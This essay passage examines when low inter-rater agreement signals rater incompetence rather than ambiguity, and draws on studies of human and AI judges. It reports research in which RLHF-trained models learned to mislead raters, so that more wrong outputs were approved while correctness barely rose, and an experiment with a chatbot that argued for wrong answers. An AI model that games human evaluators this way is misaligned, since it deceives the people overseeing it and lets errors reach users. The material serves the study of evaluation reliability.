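The same study shows that competence depends on the items. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, much more often than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Raters also improved with practice, so some of their early mistakes were probably due to a lack of skill.

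### Near ties between good answers

When raters compare two answers, agreement also depends on how different the answers are. In the Bradley–Terry model, raters split more evenly when the two answers' scores are closer.

| Gap in quality | Raters who prefer the better answer | Pairwise agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

(The kappas assume that the better answer appears equally often on the left and on the right.)

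Suppose a company has raters compare each new model's answers with those of the previous model. If an early model was much better than its predecessor and a later one is only slightly better, agreement could fall from 0.79 to 0.53, and kappa from 0.58 to 0.06, even though the raters are just as competent as before. A manager who saw only the kappas might replace the raters unnecessarily. The new raters would agree no more often, because the answers would still be nearly equal in quality.

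But raters who had become worse at noticing quality would produce the same numbers. If the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the quality gap by the rater's sensitivity, a gap of 2 with a sensitivity of 0.25 gives the same agreement as a gap of 0.5 with a sensitivity of 1. The version of cultural consensus theory that Gürkan and Suchow use has the same property, because it sets the spread of a person's errors to the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence. The model can estimate difficulty and competence separately when some people do better than others on the same items, but halving everyone's competence has the same effect as doubling the difficulty of every item.

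When raters agree less often on a newer model's answers than on an older model's, a company can mix some of the old pairs of answers in with the new ones to check whether the raters have changed. If they still agree on 79% of the old pairs, they probably haven't become careless or tired. However, this doesn't show that the new answers are nearly equal in quality, because the newer model's mistakes may be too subtle for the raters to see.

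A right answer to an exam problem is much better than a wrong one, but non-experts can find them hard to tell apart. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers, half of them wrong, to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. People who saw only the answer judged its correctness accurately 53.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If their mistakes were unrelated, two of these raters would agree about half the time, giving a kappa near zero.

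In this case, a low kappa would reflect a lack of competence. The researchers chose participants who knew some science but could not solve the problems, so we can infer little from the result about the raters that AI companies hire. It does show that two explanations, that the answers are about equally good and that the raters can't see the difference, predict the same labels. Someone has to work out the right answers to find out which explanation is true.

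### When raters agree on the wrong answer

Raters can be competent despite low agreement, or incompetent despite high agreement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 90 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The share of right answers ranged from 19% on a question about a canoe to 88% on one about a lottery. On the canoe question, two randomly chosen students would agree 69% of the time because most students made the same mistake, and a majority of five would be wrong about 95% of the time. Two students would agree just as often if 81% had answered correctly.

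The study looked for questions that people get wrong, so it doesn't show how common such questions are in annotation projects. But its main experiments are relevant to anyone who judges a persuasive AI. Participants discussed some of the questions with either a helpful chatbot, which always argued for the right answer, or an unhelpful one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Raters who never see checked answers are in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

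Training can also make a chatbot's wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people are expected to approve of. They gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, and 10 students up to ten minutes to judge each computer program. Every item had a known right answer. RLHF made raters approve more outputs but hardly made the outputs more correct.

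The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong output before and after the training. For the questions, the researchers tried two training signals. The agreement figures, which are not from the paper, show how often two raters would give a wrong output the same label if all wrong outputs were equally convincing.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted | Implied agreement on them |
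|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.50 → 0.58 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.58 → 0.50 |

The raters did worse on all three, but their agreement went up on the questions and down on the programs. Agreement is lowest when half the raters are fooled, and it rises as more of them are fooled. A company that tracked only agreement would have concluded that its raters were getting better at judging the questions.

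The raters put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the study still shows that the same people can judge one model's output adequately and another's poorly.

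Raters with relevant training can also miss errors in chatbot answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked a chatbot's answers to medical questions section by section. Pairs of raters agreed about 85% of the time. All the raters agreed on 1,339 of 1,741 sections, and they agreed that there was an error in only six of these.

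The researchers then had GPT-5 look for further errors and sent the doubtful sections to medical experts and fact-checkers. Individual raters had caught 21% of the errors as judged by the experts, and 20% as judged by the fact-checkers. If two raters each catch 21% of errors independently, they will both miss 62% of them, and each shared miss counts as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, which suggested a problem. But because the raters marked errors so rarely, alpha couldn't show whether they had missed a few errors or hundreds.

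The 21% figure may be too harsh, because the raters were instructed not to check references, while the experts could count a false citation as an error. The experts also read comments that pointed out possible mistakes, which may have swayed them. But in 35% of their judgements, the experts found a major error before reading any comments, so these explanations don't account for everything. The experts were also an imperfect standard, since two of them disagreed about 19% of the time.

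Treating the raters' consensus as the truth would also have discredited a useful tool. Scored against the sections on which all raters agreed, GPT-5 had a precision of 2%, so nearly all its warnings looked like false alarms. Scored against labels that included the experts' decisions, its precision was 90%. (That figure is flattering, because GPT-5 had nominated many of the sections that the experts reviewed.)

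### Does confident contradiction reveal unreliable judges?

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, proposes a way to tell ambiguous items from unreliable AI judges without an answer key. Judges should all be uncertain about an ambiguous item, so if they confidently contradict each other, they are unreliable.

The study asked four language models whether a fixed check could settle a rule or the rule needed judgement. For example, a few lines of code can check "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", but "the disclosure is adequate" needs a judge. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases (kappas of 0.92 to 0.99) but poorly on conditions taken from regulations (0.20 to 0.50). Rhodes argues that this disagreement is "a bug, not humility", because the models gave opposite answers, disagreed on only part of the material, and often changed their answers when the wording changed.

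The opposite answers are weak evidence that the models were confident, because the instructions forbade hedging. A model that is 51% sure a check is enough and one that is 49% sure must give opposite labels, although their estimates hardly differ. Ambiguity in the rules could also explain why the disagreement was limited to part of the material, since it would cause disagreement only where the rules are unclear.

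The models' labels also conflicted less than you would expect from the kappas. GPT-4o labeled 41 of 231 conditions as ones a fixed check could settle, and Llama 3.1 labeled 145 that way. Llama's 145 included 39 of GPT-4o's 41, so the labels differed mostly because GPT-4o was stricter. But on the rules for an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o was more lenient. A fixed difference in standards can't explain that reversal, so the reversal is better evidence of unreliability than the overall disagreement.

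The strongest part of the argument is the test with changed wording. When Rhodes put the same condition into a different neutral template, Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% of the disputed conditions, compared with 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44%, compared with 7%. The other two models showed no such clear difference. But like a retest, this test can't distinguish an unreliable judge from one who finds the case finely balanced.

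The criterion can give the wrong result when applied to people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters could have shown doubt by leaving their slider between two answers, but on about a fifth of the sentence pairs their ratings formed two clusters. A reader who thinks swatting is always forceful may never notice that someone else could disagree, and so has no reason to hesitate. Raters can therefore contradict each other confidently on an ambiguous item when each sees only one reading.

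The criterion could go badly wrong when applied to the four crowds. The raters with two defensible readings of "safe" are all competent, but they confidently contradict each other. The guessers know nothing about drug interactions, and if they are honest, they all report being unsure. Under the criterion, we would call the competent raters unreliable and attribute the guessers' disagreement to an ambiguous item.

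Raters' reported confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for people who check the work of AI agents. With it, users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

Rhodes concedes that some conditions are ambiguous and that reasonable annotators would disagree on them. The advice not to rely on one model's label for these conditions is sound whether the disagreement comes from ambiguity or unreliability. But judging competence requires knowing which of these is the cause, and the criterion doesn't show that.

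The study also found that stricter instructions can produce agreement without much accuracy. Longer instructions, with boundary rules and worked examples, made the models unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions that had previously divided them. Their new consensus was right 57.7% of the time, up slightly from 49.3% for their old majority vote. Always answering that a fixed check was enough would have been right on 74.6% of the same conditions. Instructions with different, equally correct examples made the models unanimous on a partly different set of conditions, and that consensus was right 75.9% of the time. The "right" labels came from another language model, so these figures are less certain than they look.

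### Two opposite mistakes

It is a mistake to excuse incompetence as a difference of opinion. Some people think antibiotics cure flu, and a project that keeps every label for the sake of pluralism will train its chatbot to repeat that error. The mistake is most tempting when an item looks subjective but isn't. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports that graders of AI-written mathematical proofs agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic, and attributes the lower figure to more subjective judgement.

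Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, because graders had eight categories to fill in and could reasonably file the same flaw in different places. But whether one step of a proof follows from another is a matter of fact, so if one grader calls a step invalid and another calls it fine, one of them has probably made a mistake. Asking each grader to point to the faulty step would show whether they disagreed about the mathematics or only about the category.

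The opposite mistake, dismissing valid dissent as incompetence, is hard to notice because it seems to improve the data. Suppose the company removes every rater who considers readers other than the patient. The remaining raters agree on all the answers, and kappa rises from 0.36 to 1. The company can't tell from the labels that it has fired half of a fully competent workforce and lost every warning about harm to other people.

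Even when incompetence causes the low agreement, a rise in agreement doesn't show that the company removed the right raters. Kappa goes to 1 whether the company removes the raters who believe antibiotics treat viral infections or the raters who know they don't, but accuracy rises from 68% to 100% in the first case and falls to 36% in the second.

Methods that score judges by their agreement with one another carry the same risk. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark for language models, rates each model as a judge by how well its ratings match those of the other models. According to the paper, this is justified only if the truth is the one thing competent judges have in common, and on questions of taste it would count conformity as competence.

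Whether it is worse to keep a misconception or to remove dissenters depends on the project. If raters are labeling facts, such as whether a drug interaction is dangerous, keeping a misconception can hurt people. If the labels record what people find offensive, removing dissenters discards opinions the project was meant to collect.

### When is a verdict on competence justified?

Low agreement is a good reason to investigate. To conclude that a rater lacks competence on a particular kind of item, a project needs to show that the rater often gives those items labels that can't be defended under the instructions. It can show this by comparing the labels with checked answers or by examining the rater's reasons. Disagreement with the majority, low confidence and inconsistency on a retest can't show it by themselves.

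The checked items should be as hard as the real ones. Many projects test raters on items that nearly everyone gets right, which is a good way to catch people who aren't reading. But in the four crowds, the guessers and the people with the misconception would get every clear answer right. The raters who make slips would get 80% right and fail a test with a pass mark of 90%, although they are more accurate overall than the guessers. A project could include harder items with known answers by planting errors in AI outputs, using programs it can run against thorough tests, or having specialists work through a sample without a time limit.

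A few checked items are not enough to judge one rater. A rater who gets 16 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. For a rater who gets 80 out of 100 right, the range is about 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to distinguish them from one who is right 68% of the time. Projects that give each rater only a few dozen items can judge the group more reliably than the individuals.

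Before blaming the raters, a project should also test whether the task is at fault. It can give clearer instructions to some raters, chosen at random as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, and see whether their labels improve on the checked items. Agreement alone would be misleading here, as it was with Rhodes's longer instructions. Berlin and Swanda cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which the number of categories and the intensity of rater training both affected agreement, so a low kappa could be a reason to simplify the task or to train the raters better.

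Even on items where competent people can defend different labels, checking a rater's answers can expose some failures. A rater may choose a defensible label for a reason that misstates what the chatbot said, or may be unable to give any reason. One such case proves little, since people often explain good judgements badly. Repeated cases are evidence against the rater's competence, even when every label matches the majority.
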